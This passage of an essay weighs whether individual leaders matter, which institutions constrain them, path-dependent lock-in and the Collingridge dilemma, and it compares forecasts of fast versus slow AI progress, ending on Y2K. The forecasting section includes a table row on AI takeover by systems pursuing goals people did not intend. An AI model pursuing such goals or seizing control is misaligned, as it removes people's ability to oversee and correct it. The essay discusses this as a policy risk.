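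Barnett has made a similar argument himself. In an article that Drago quotes, he put the chance of human wages falling below the level needed to stay alive at about one in three within twenty years, and two in three within a hundred. Mechanize replies that people would live on investments, charity and government payments. It adds that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income, although the wealthy would prefer them not to. This is true, but voters won most of those programmes while employers and governments still depended on their work and taxes. Keller worried that full automation would end that dependence.

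## Do individual leaders, and their ethics, change outcomes?

Allen's model accounts for a century of British wages without including individual prime ministers or mill owners. A different cabinet might have given the weavers a minimum wage in 1808, but there is no way to test this. People who appeal to the conscience of those now running AI companies and governments are claiming both that it matters who is in charge and that it matters whether that person is ethical. These claims need separate evidence, because a leader's skill or incompetence can change a great deal without ethics playing a part, and an ethical leader may change nothing.

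### National leaders who died in office

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an election or a coup is a poor way to measure a leader's effect. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) instead studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because economic trouble may provoke an assassination, and had usable growth figures for 57 of the other deaths.

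For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Growth rises and falls anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries. It did, and the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. If J is the actual variance divided by the normal variance, the effect of leaders on growth is roughly

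θ = σ√((J − 1)/T)

Here σ is the usual variation in a country's annual growth (about 6 percentage points), T is the five-year period, and the formula assumes that one leader's quality is unrelated to the next one's. With J at 1.312, θ is about 1.5. A leader who is one standard deviation better than another therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which over a decade would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise be.

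On average the deaths neither raised nor lowered growth, as one would expect if some successors were better and others worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Either case could be a coincidence, and growth hardly changed after many of the other deaths, so the statistical test is stronger evidence than the examples.

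Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality corresponded to a difference of about 2.1 percentage points in annual growth. They could detect no effect in democracies. Even among autocrats, they found effects only where there were no political parties, and those effects were strong. They conclude, as the sociologist Max Weber had argued, that leaders matter when other institutions are weak.

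The result for democracies is easy to overstate. The method compares a leader with his or her successor, so it will detect no effect if a party replaces a dead prime minister with a like-minded colleague, even if prime ministers matter a great deal. Growth is also only one outcome. Jones and Olken saw no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

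Leaders matter in general, but it is hard to tell which ones do. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual national leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Easterly and Pennings explain that Jones and Olken measured how widely leaders vary, which does not answer citizens' questions about a particular leader. If economists with decades of data can seldom tell who was good for growth, voters and company directors choosing a leader in advance will find it harder.

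### Chief executives

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for similar effects in large American companies. They followed just over 500 top managers across about 600 companies, all of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. They first accounted for differences between companies, years and financial conditions, then added a term for each manager. On average, these terms explained more than four additional percentage points of the variation in company decisions. The explained share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of takeovers, and from 72% to 77% for return on assets, a measure of profitability.

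Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that the managers had caused these differences, because companies do not hire executives at random. A board that has already decided to buy its competitors will look for someone with a record of doing so, and what looks like the new executive's style may be the board's plan.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested this by comparing departures that boards chose with departures forced by outside events. Company policies changed by unusually large amounts after the first kind but not after the second. They also found no sign that managers carried a style from one employer to the next, and argued that the standard statistical test for such styles was unsuitable. An earlier version of the study, which they summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. It found no unusual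 change in investment, debt, asset growth or profitability after chief executives died, fell ill or, in some of the tests, retired. Policies changed most when boards had a larger pool of candidates, which suggests that executives still have some influence, in that boards pick the style they want and the new executive supplies it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), which identified 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. In the four days around a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average, too little to distinguish from chance. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Shareholders tended to lose when a young founder died and gain when an old one did. Shareholders' first reactions were also fairly accurate.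 Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

Jenter and colleagues agree with Fee and colleagues that profits do not change on average, and attribute this to good and bad effects cancelling out. This cannot fully reconcile the two studies, because Fee and colleagues also looked for unusual variability, which cancelling would not hide. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of death studied, since a company whose chief executive is ill for months has time to prepare. Fee and colleagues combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness, and Jenter and colleagues found unusually varied changes in profits only after the sudden ones.

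*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examined how companies performed when their chief executives were hospitalised but kept their jobs. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, the data covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies. A stay of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7% that year. Chief executives' stays cost companies more than twice as much as those of other senior managers. The losses were larger in fast-growing industries that depend on skilled staff, and in companies where power was concentrated at the top.

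That description fits most frontier developers, although they are far larger than the Danish companies. On balance, the evidence suggests that some executives make a considerable difference and that their influence varies widely. But these studies all measure leaders' effects on profits, share prices or growth, not whether a leader was honest or how a company affected people outside it.

### What employees say about ethical leaders

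Researchers who study ethical leadership mostly ask employees about their bosses. Many still use the questionnaire that Brown, Treviño and Harrison (2005) built in *Ethical leadership*. Employees say how far they agree with ten statements, such as that their boss disciplines people who break ethical standards, or asks what the right thing to do is when making a decision. The average is the leader's score. The questionnaire is based on social learning theory, which holds that people copy those with status and notice which behaviour is rewarded and which is punished.

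*Ethical leadership* found that employees who rated their leaders as more ethical also thought them more effective, were more satisfied and dedicated, and were more willing to report problems to management. Willingness to report problems matters most for a dangerous technology, because engineers often see a fault before executives do. Meta-analyses of many such surveys have since found that employees of highly rated leaders also behave more ethically and think their bosses treat them more fairly. Employees who give their leaders low ratings report more misconduct at work. *A meta‐analytic test of the differential pathways linking ethical leadership* describes the reasons for these links as not fully understood.

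Brown has described such links as causal, telling Penn State that ethical leadership "results in a number of important outcomes". Surveys of followers cannot show this, because the same person usually rates the boss and answers the other questions. Suppose liking one's boss has a correlation of 0.7 with both the ethics rating one gives and one's job satisfaction. Even if nothing else connects the rating and satisfaction, they will have a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), which looks impressive. Causation may also run the other way, since it is easier for a manager to be fair and patient with a team that is doing well. Or conscientious people may choose to work for conscientious bosses.

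Meta-analysis does not fix these problems, because averaging a hundred surveys with the same flaw only makes the flawed estimate more precise. Ratings of ethical leadership also overlap heavily with ratings of other admired kinds of leadership, such as inspirational leadership, so employees may partly be reporting that they have a good boss. A better study would randomly assign some managers to training in ethical leadership and then use complaints, audits or safety reports to record what their staff did, but few studies do this. *Ethical Leadership on the Rise?* (Amory, Wille and colleagues, 2024) reported that nobody had yet systematically checked whether the corporate scandals of the early 2000s had made leaders more ethical.

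Even if the link is causal, it concerns how people behave inside an organisation. Staff may admire an executive for fairness and candour while their company sells something that harms people outside it.

### Responsibility to people who are not in the room

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics also had this limitation, because its rules had developed for dealings between people who lived close together and at the same time. Modern technology can affect people centuries from now, who cannot complain or bargain. Jonas therefore proposed a new duty to act only in ways compatible with the continued existence of genuine human life. His models of responsibility were the parent and the statesman, who owe others care even if they get none in return.

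He also argued that leaders should give more weight to the gloomier forecast when forecasts conflict. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own interests, but nobody may gamble with the whole of humanity, however large the possible gain. This rule works best when caution is safe. It gives little guidance to a leader who fears disaster if her country builds a technology and also fears disaster if a hostile government builds it first, and many of the people making decisions about AI believe they are in that position.

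Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, puts less trust in any single rule. She argues in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that the effects of new technologies have become too hard to predict for fixed principles to cover them, so people need character traits that help them judge unfamiliar cases well. She names twelve such virtues, drawing on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhist thought. Humility, for instance, means recognising the limits of what one knows and can control, and courage means fearing and hoping for the right things in the right measure, whereas Jonas emphasised fear. She says people acquire these virtues through long practice, with support from schools, professions and communities, so her proposal requires much more than a few virtuous chief executives.

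However, good people can behave badly under pressure. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee priests and ministers to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were already late. The sample was tiny, but the result gives some reason to doubt that good people will behave well in the middle of a race.

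### Petrov and Arkhipov

People who argue that character can hold under far worse pressure usually cite two Soviet officers. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles were too few for a real first strike, that the system was new and he distrusted it, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning.

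Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He assessed warnings for commanders above him, who had other sources and would have had to persuade the political leadership. Popular versions leave out these steps and say that his report of an attack would have set off a full nuclear response. Russia's mission to the UN, an interested party, said in 2006 that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with a few minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov removed a serious danger, but nobody knows how likely war would have been if he had reported an attack.

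Petrov's choice was also partly a technical judgment, since he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses. He believed that the career soldiers who worked the other shifts would have reported an attack. If he was right, it mattered who was on duty that night, though perhaps more because of his training than his ethics.

The story of Vasili Arkhipov has changed more in the retelling. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew was suffering from extreme heat and bad air, and had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. In the familiar version, three officers had to agree before firing it, and two voted yes but Arkhipov voted no.

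It is doubtful that the vote took place. Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board, who described the captain, Valentin Savitsky, losing his temper and ordering the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Another submarine captain from the same mission doubted that Savitsky ever gave that order. In later recollections, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew over firing flares and Savitsky thought he was under attack. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, noticed that the Americans were signalling and stopped the dive.

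Historians therefore have good reason to think Arkhipov had a calming influence, but little reason to think there was a formal vote. He was senior enough for the captain to listen to him, and he happened to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three.

Both men could make a difference because of their positions. The decision took minutes, it had to go through them or someone beside them, and nobody had time to replace them. Their restraint also gave no advantage to a rival. None of this is true of an AI executive who holds back, because competitors can keep working for months while her board considers replacing her.

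### The Franck Report

The scientists who worked on the atomic bomb were in a weaker position than either officer. In June 1945 seven of them at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, advised the American government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They suggested first demonstrating it to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Their main argument was that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for a postwar agreement to prevent an arms race.

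Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials if America got the bomb first. He took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with an aide. A panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee advising Stimson continued to recommend military use. In July Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

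The episode counts against the idea that a few people of conscience can redirect a powerful technology late in its development. By June 1945 the government had spent about two billion dollars, the army controlled the bomb, and the scientists had no way to withhold it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos some months earlier, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but his departure did not noticeably slow the work. The scientists also disagreed with one another. When the laboratory's managers polled 150 Chicago scientists in July, the largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Some of them may have taken "military demonstration" to include bombing a city.

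Following Franck's advice might not have changed much. Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb, and he had his own reasons to want one. But the scientists foresaw the arms race, and some of them were more effective after the war. They successfully lobbied Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-wrote the report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

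### Does competition remove leaders who hold back?

If Dafoe's theory is right that rivalry between groups selects the arrangements that survive, it may be unwise to rely on good leaders. If a chief executive delays a profitable product, customers and staff may go to a competitor, and directors will look for someone faster. A government that gives up an advantage may lose an election or a war. Eventually the people still in charge are those who went ahead, whatever they had first believed. Anyone who accepts this will want rules that bind every competitor and will care less about who runs each one.

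How strongly this argument applies to AI depends on how quickly such selection works. If there were equal numbers of cautious and incautious leaders at the start, and each year a cautious leader had an 80% chance of keeping her job and an incautious one 90%, cautious leaders would make up 41% of those still in post after three years and 24% after ten. The numbers are invented, but people who expect AGI within a few years cannot also assume that competition will have weeded out cautious leaders by then. If AGI does arrive that soon, the leaders already in charge may make most of the decisions that matter.

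Jenter and colleagues found some evidence that companies are slow to remove leaders who cost them money. Share prices often rose when a long-serving chief executive died suddenly, which would not happen if boards always replaced costly leaders promptly. This slowness could also protect an executive who gives up profit for safety, but it protects reckless founders equally well.

Selection can also happen before anyone becomes a leader. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build do not usually apply to run the company building it. AI is a partial exception, because founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about its dangers when they started those companies. They may or may not have acted on those warnings under competitive pressure.

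Jones and Olken's findings also support the case for institutions. In autocracies with political parties, a change of leader had no detectable effect on growth. A company with little outside oversight and a founder who controls its board is more like a personal dictatorship than a democracy in this respect. If the comparison holds, the character of a few AI executives matters a great deal at present. That is also a reason to put them under stronger constraints, since nobody can be sure their character will be good.

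### Who builds the institutions?

Leaders often create the constraints themselves. Machel's successor in Mozambique, Joaquim Chissano, moved the country towards multiparty elections and made peace with the rebels, which limited his own power and that of the presidents after him. A ruinous war and disappearing Soviet support pushed him to do this, but rulers elsewhere in similar trouble have chosen to fight on. Similarly, Paul Berg postponed his own experiment and wrote to other biologists before there were rules on recombinant DNA.

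Character and institutions can also strengthen each other. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, who had recently joined the agency, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was inadequate, while the company pressed her and complained to her superiors. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Franck could only write a worried letter, but the law gave Kelsey the power to block the drug. A more compliant reviewer might not have used it. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, which made it easier for later reviewers to hold back a drug.

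Citizens may reasonably object to depending on such leaders at all. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, Representative Ro Khanna said that voluntary steps were not enough. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes him complaining that AI executives behave like a "priesthood" and keep everyone else in the dark. He wanted civil and criminal liability for companies whose AI breaks the law. His colleague Ted Lieu thanked Amodei for his leadership but asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off, now and in the future.

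Khanna's demand would make sense even if every AI executive were a good person. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who live at the mercy of a kind master are still unfree, because the master may change his mind or die. Jonas was less worried about this, and thought a well-meaning and well-informed autocracy might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices that future generations need. The record of autocrats makes relying on one unwise. Their countries' fortunes depend more on who is in charge than those of democracies do, and people under a bad autocrat have no regular way to remove him.

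Accountability also has limits, because elections, courts and inquiries usually come after the event and depend on people knowing what their leaders are doing. In the summer of 1945 the American public did not know that the atomic bomb existed, and only a handful of members of Congress did. Voters could not judge Truman's decision to use it at the ballot box until November 1948, more than three years after Hiroshima.

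## Why plan before the effects of a technology are known?

American voters learned what an atomic bomb did to a city too late to stop Truman from using one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a slower version of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they have seen the harm, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

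*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it grow up around it. Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Refineries and car makers designed their products around it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped only in 2021.

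But the dilemma is a matter of degree. Public-health scientists warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would slowly poison people, although they could not prove it. Governments eventually phased out both leaded petrol and CFCs. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma at all. His own wording leaves some room for this, since he called control difficult and "not rarely impossible" rather than always impossible.

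Collingridge advised people to rely less on forecasts and to prefer decisions they could easily correct. A government that took his advice might use several kinds of power station, so that it could close a kind that proved dangerous. How much this advice matters depends on how quickly early choices become hard to undo.

### How an accident can pick a winner

The economist Brian Arthur worked out one reason why early choices last. He set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), first issued by the Austrian research institute IIASA.

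Suppose two technologies, A and B, go on sale together. Half of the buyers are engineers, who prefer A, and half are artists, who prefer B. Each earlier sale of a technology makes it a little more useful to everyone, perhaps because more people can repair it or write software for it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers already sold, the benefits to the next buyer are:

| Next buyer | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
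|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 + 0.2n_A | 6 + 0.2n_B |
| Artist | 6 + 0.2n_A | 10 + 0.2n_B |

At first everyone buys what they naturally prefer. But an artist will switch to A if 6 + 0.2n_A is greater than 10 + 0.2n_B, which happens once A is more than 20 sales ahead. From then on both kinds of buyer choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B if it gets that far ahead.

Until then, each sale is a coin toss, because the next customer is equally likely to be an engineer or an artist. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk that stops when either technology is 21 sales ahead. If A leads by d sales, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42, which is one in two at the start and two in three once A is seven sales ahead. On average, it takes 441 sales for one technology to win. Nobody could predict the winner from what buyers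 want, because their preferences are evenly balanced.

The cost of reversing the result rises quickly. When A's lead reaches 21, an artist prefers it by only 0.2, so a tiny subsidy would persuade her to choose B. A hundred sales later, she prefers A by 20.2, twice what B was originally worth to her.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose each sale of B adds 0.3 to its benefit, while each sale of A still adds 0.2. If 30 of the first 35 buyers happen to be engineers, perhaps because the products went on sale first in an engineering town, the next artist gets 12 from A and 11.5 from B. Artists then buy A too, and so does everyone from then on. After 1,000 sales of A, an engineer gets 210 from it, but would have got 306 from B after the same number of sales. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that lock-in can be worse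 when people choose according to what they expect others to buy.

The result depends on each technology becoming more useful as it spreads. If each became less useful instead, any lead would shrink and the effects of chance would average out. *Path Dependence* explains that railway gauges become more useful as they spread because a track width is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use the same one. In AI, standards for how software agents identify themselves and deal with one another may work the same way. Switching chatbots is much easier than changing such a standard, provided users can take their records with them.

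### The keyboard argument

QWERTY, the usual arrangement of letters on an English keyboard, dates from typewriters of the 1870s. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David made it the standard example of harmful lock-in. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak's arrangement, patented in 1936, was supposedly much faster, and a US Navy test in 1944 appeared to show that retraining typists paid for itself within days.

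Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in 1990. They found that the Navy had treated the two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak was probably involved in the test. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on his keyboard needed about a hundred hours to regain their old speed, and then improved less than QWERTY typists who got the same extra practice. Videotape is a similar case. IIASA describes the losing Betamax format as technologically better than VHS, but the first Betamax tapes held only one hour, while early VHS tapes held two, enough for most films.

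Liebowitz and Margolis also argue more generally that harmful lock-in is rare, because the owner of a better product can profit by lending it out, cutting its price or paying for training until enough people have switched. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw similarly argues that "lock-in" should cover only cases where people are stuck with something worse than an available alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis count a mistake as a market failure only if people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time, which excludes choices that look bad only in hindsight.

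They are probably right about keyboards. But the Collingridge dilemma is mostly about choices that look bad only in hindsight, and a society can be stuck with those even without a market failure. Their remedy also depends on an owner who profits when people switch. In 1925, nobody could have made much money by selling motorists cleaner air for their neighbours' children. Early public decisions are therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the harms fall on third parties.

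### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could leave very little time between learning what a technology does and losing the chance to change it. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. The Manhattan Project would then take three months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

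They expect such a decade because the capacity for AI research is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. These trends could support 25 times as many AI workers each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match the total research effort of humans within a decade or two. After that, AI would determine how fast total effort grew.

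More effort does not produce progress in proportion. In the kind of model they use, technology A grows at the rate

R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort. A value of λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate one another's work, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. If λ were 0.5, progress ten times as fast would need a hundred times the effort, and more as A rose. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. (Elsewhere they give ten billion-fold as the lower figure without explaining the difference.) Even the smaller figure is a thousand times what they need.

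The model's weak point is its assumption that research depends mainly on thinking. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its design. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could plan better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that mathematics or computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. This is a good reason to expect many discoveries, but a century of progress in mathematics alone would cause fewer emergencies than a century of progress in every field. Weapons and factories also take time to build.

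### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling would greatly affect how well the future goes. A natural objection is that people need to solve only one of them now. If humans make superintelligent AI that reliably does what they want, it can deal with the rest, and if they fail, the rest will not matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point, for example, in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster. Their answers for some of the main challenges are roughly these:

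| Challenge | What could go wrong | Can it wait for better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals that people did not intend seize control | No, because it could happen before anyone has AI they can trust |
| Concentrated power | A small group runs an army or a state with AI that always obeys | No, because that group would then control the later AI too |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered germs, swarms of tiny drones, far larger nuclear arsenals | Mostly not, because defences must be ready first |
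| Public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or they stop trusting good evidence | Partly not, because the damage could come before the remedy |
| Digital minds | Companies create AI that can suffer, or new rights help AI to gain power | Partly, though early laws may set lasting precedents |
| Resources in space | One country turns a brief lead into permanent dominance | Partly, though a treaty made soon could last for decades |
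| Nanotechnology and ways to alter people's preferences | New weapons, or beliefs that nobody can later revise | Mostly yes, because these will probably come late |

Some solutions need an early start. Treaties take years to negotiate, and most of the politicians and chief executives in office when AI takes off will have been chosen beforehand. Other solutions are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after the arrival of superintelligence, and the value it places on power is the square root of its share. The gamble is worth 0.20 to it and a guaranteed fifth of the total is worth 0.45, so it should agree to share. It would no longer have this reason to share after winning. The Baruch negotiations of 1946 began when one side already had the bomb. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a promise to share would be very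 hard to make believable, since the winner would be strong enough to break it.

They would also prepare in more ordinary ways. Democratic countries would spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no single group controlled them. Officials would get secure AI tools and learn to use them before a crisis. Developers would decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gave it an order that might be unconstitutional. Governments would stockpile equipment that protects people from germs and install ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air.

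Their suggestion to speed up some AI progress now looks riskier than the others. They say it could make the later explosion less abrupt, because fewer easy improvements would remain. That may be true, but speeding up would also leave people less time to prepare, and nobody could undo the progress if the theory were wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study computer science at Princeton, expect people to have much more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They describe four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: the invention of a method, the making of products that use it, the decision to adopt those products, and the wider changes in firms, habits and laws that follow.

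Electricity is their main example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help before the doctor has made a diagnosis. Headlines about adoption can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

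Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that none of this depends on AI ceasing to improve. Benefits and risks come mainly from use, so people can intervene at many points between development and use. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can foresee social effects well enough to write specific rules for them. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AI's abilities remarkably well but was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but few expected chatbots to worsen users' delusions by agreeing with them.

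Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means building society's ability to limit and recover from harm before knowing exactly what the harm will be. They would fund research on how criminals use AI, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts into government and help defenders adopt AI. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help no matter which view of AI proved correct. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and fail everywhere at once if somebody found a way around it.

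In May 2026 they defended this approach against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), he agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers justified unusual government powers. They concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker need not reorganise a company first. But they point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, and that defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

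They also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. This explanation weakens their case, because the slow institutions that delay the use of AI in offices and hospitals will also delay the defences. If attackers can get dangerous abilities within months, as they expect, a policy that depends on a slow government becoming competent is also risky.

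### Where the forecasts differ

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress is more likely than not to happen within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Both pairs want governments to understand AI better, and both fear concentrated power.

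Economic data up to May 2026 looked normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's essay, growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it is little evidence for or against MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because the acceleration they describe begins only when AI matches human researchers. National averages can also hide the ruin of particular trades, as they did with the handloom weavers.

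The two sides also disagree about whether AI that improves AI would change much. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that software improvements could drive further improvements at an accelerating pace. For this to happen, doubling the research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI would still have to wait for experiments, customers and regulators. Yet they admit in a footnote to their 2025 guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they wrote in the guide that researchers were nowhere close to. OpenAI's "High" self-improvement rating for GPT-6.2 Astra makes that claim hard to defend, although the rating is the company's own and helping researchers is a long way from a process that runs by itself.

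Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that risks come mainly from use. OpenAI's pause in training that autumn, when it also cut its most capable systems off from the internet, seems to conflict with this claim, because a company should not need to isolate a model it has not yet sold if the claim is right. They could reasonably answer that giving a model internet access is itself a kind of use, and that isolating it is the sort of ordinary engineering control they recommend. But then the relevant controls must start inside the laboratory, where the public has the least influence.

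Their most testable predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A public tournament could test the forecasting claim. The persuasion claim is harder to test because many experiments ask people to give a small sum to charity, which people often do willingly. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore cast some doubt on the prediction but not refute it.

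### The year 2000 problem

Past preparations can show whether early planning helps, which neither side's forecasts can do yet. In the 1960s programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, when computers would treat 00 as earlier than 99. The American programmer Bob Bemer was publishing warnings by 1971. Changing the format would have cost little at that time, but it became a huge job because banks, power companies and governments kept building on the old format for decades.

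Common estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing computers for the year 2000 run from $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Very little happened when the date arrived, but some errors did harm people. A computer in Sheffield, England, got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed the error until May.

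Italy, Russia and South Korea started late on the Y2K bug or spent comparatively little on it, and they had no worse trouble than the United States. Many American schools and small firms that did almost nothing also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed most minor systems only if they failed.

The good results in places that did little suggest that the last tens of billions bought much less than the first, but they don't show that nobody needed to prepare. Some of the countries that spent little depended less on old computers, and countries that started late could use corrected software that others had already paid for. A bank that lost track of its loans could not have just waited for complaints. Some of the money also had lasting value. Organisations made the first complete lists of the systems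 they relied on, and backup arrangements from 1999 reportedly helped some New York firms recover after the attacks of September 2001.

This case was also unusually easy to plan for. Everyone knew the date and the cause, engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and owners who did nothing would bear much of the damage themselves. AI has no agreed deadline, and much of the possible harm would fall on people who do not own it.

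### What the pandemic showed about preparedness

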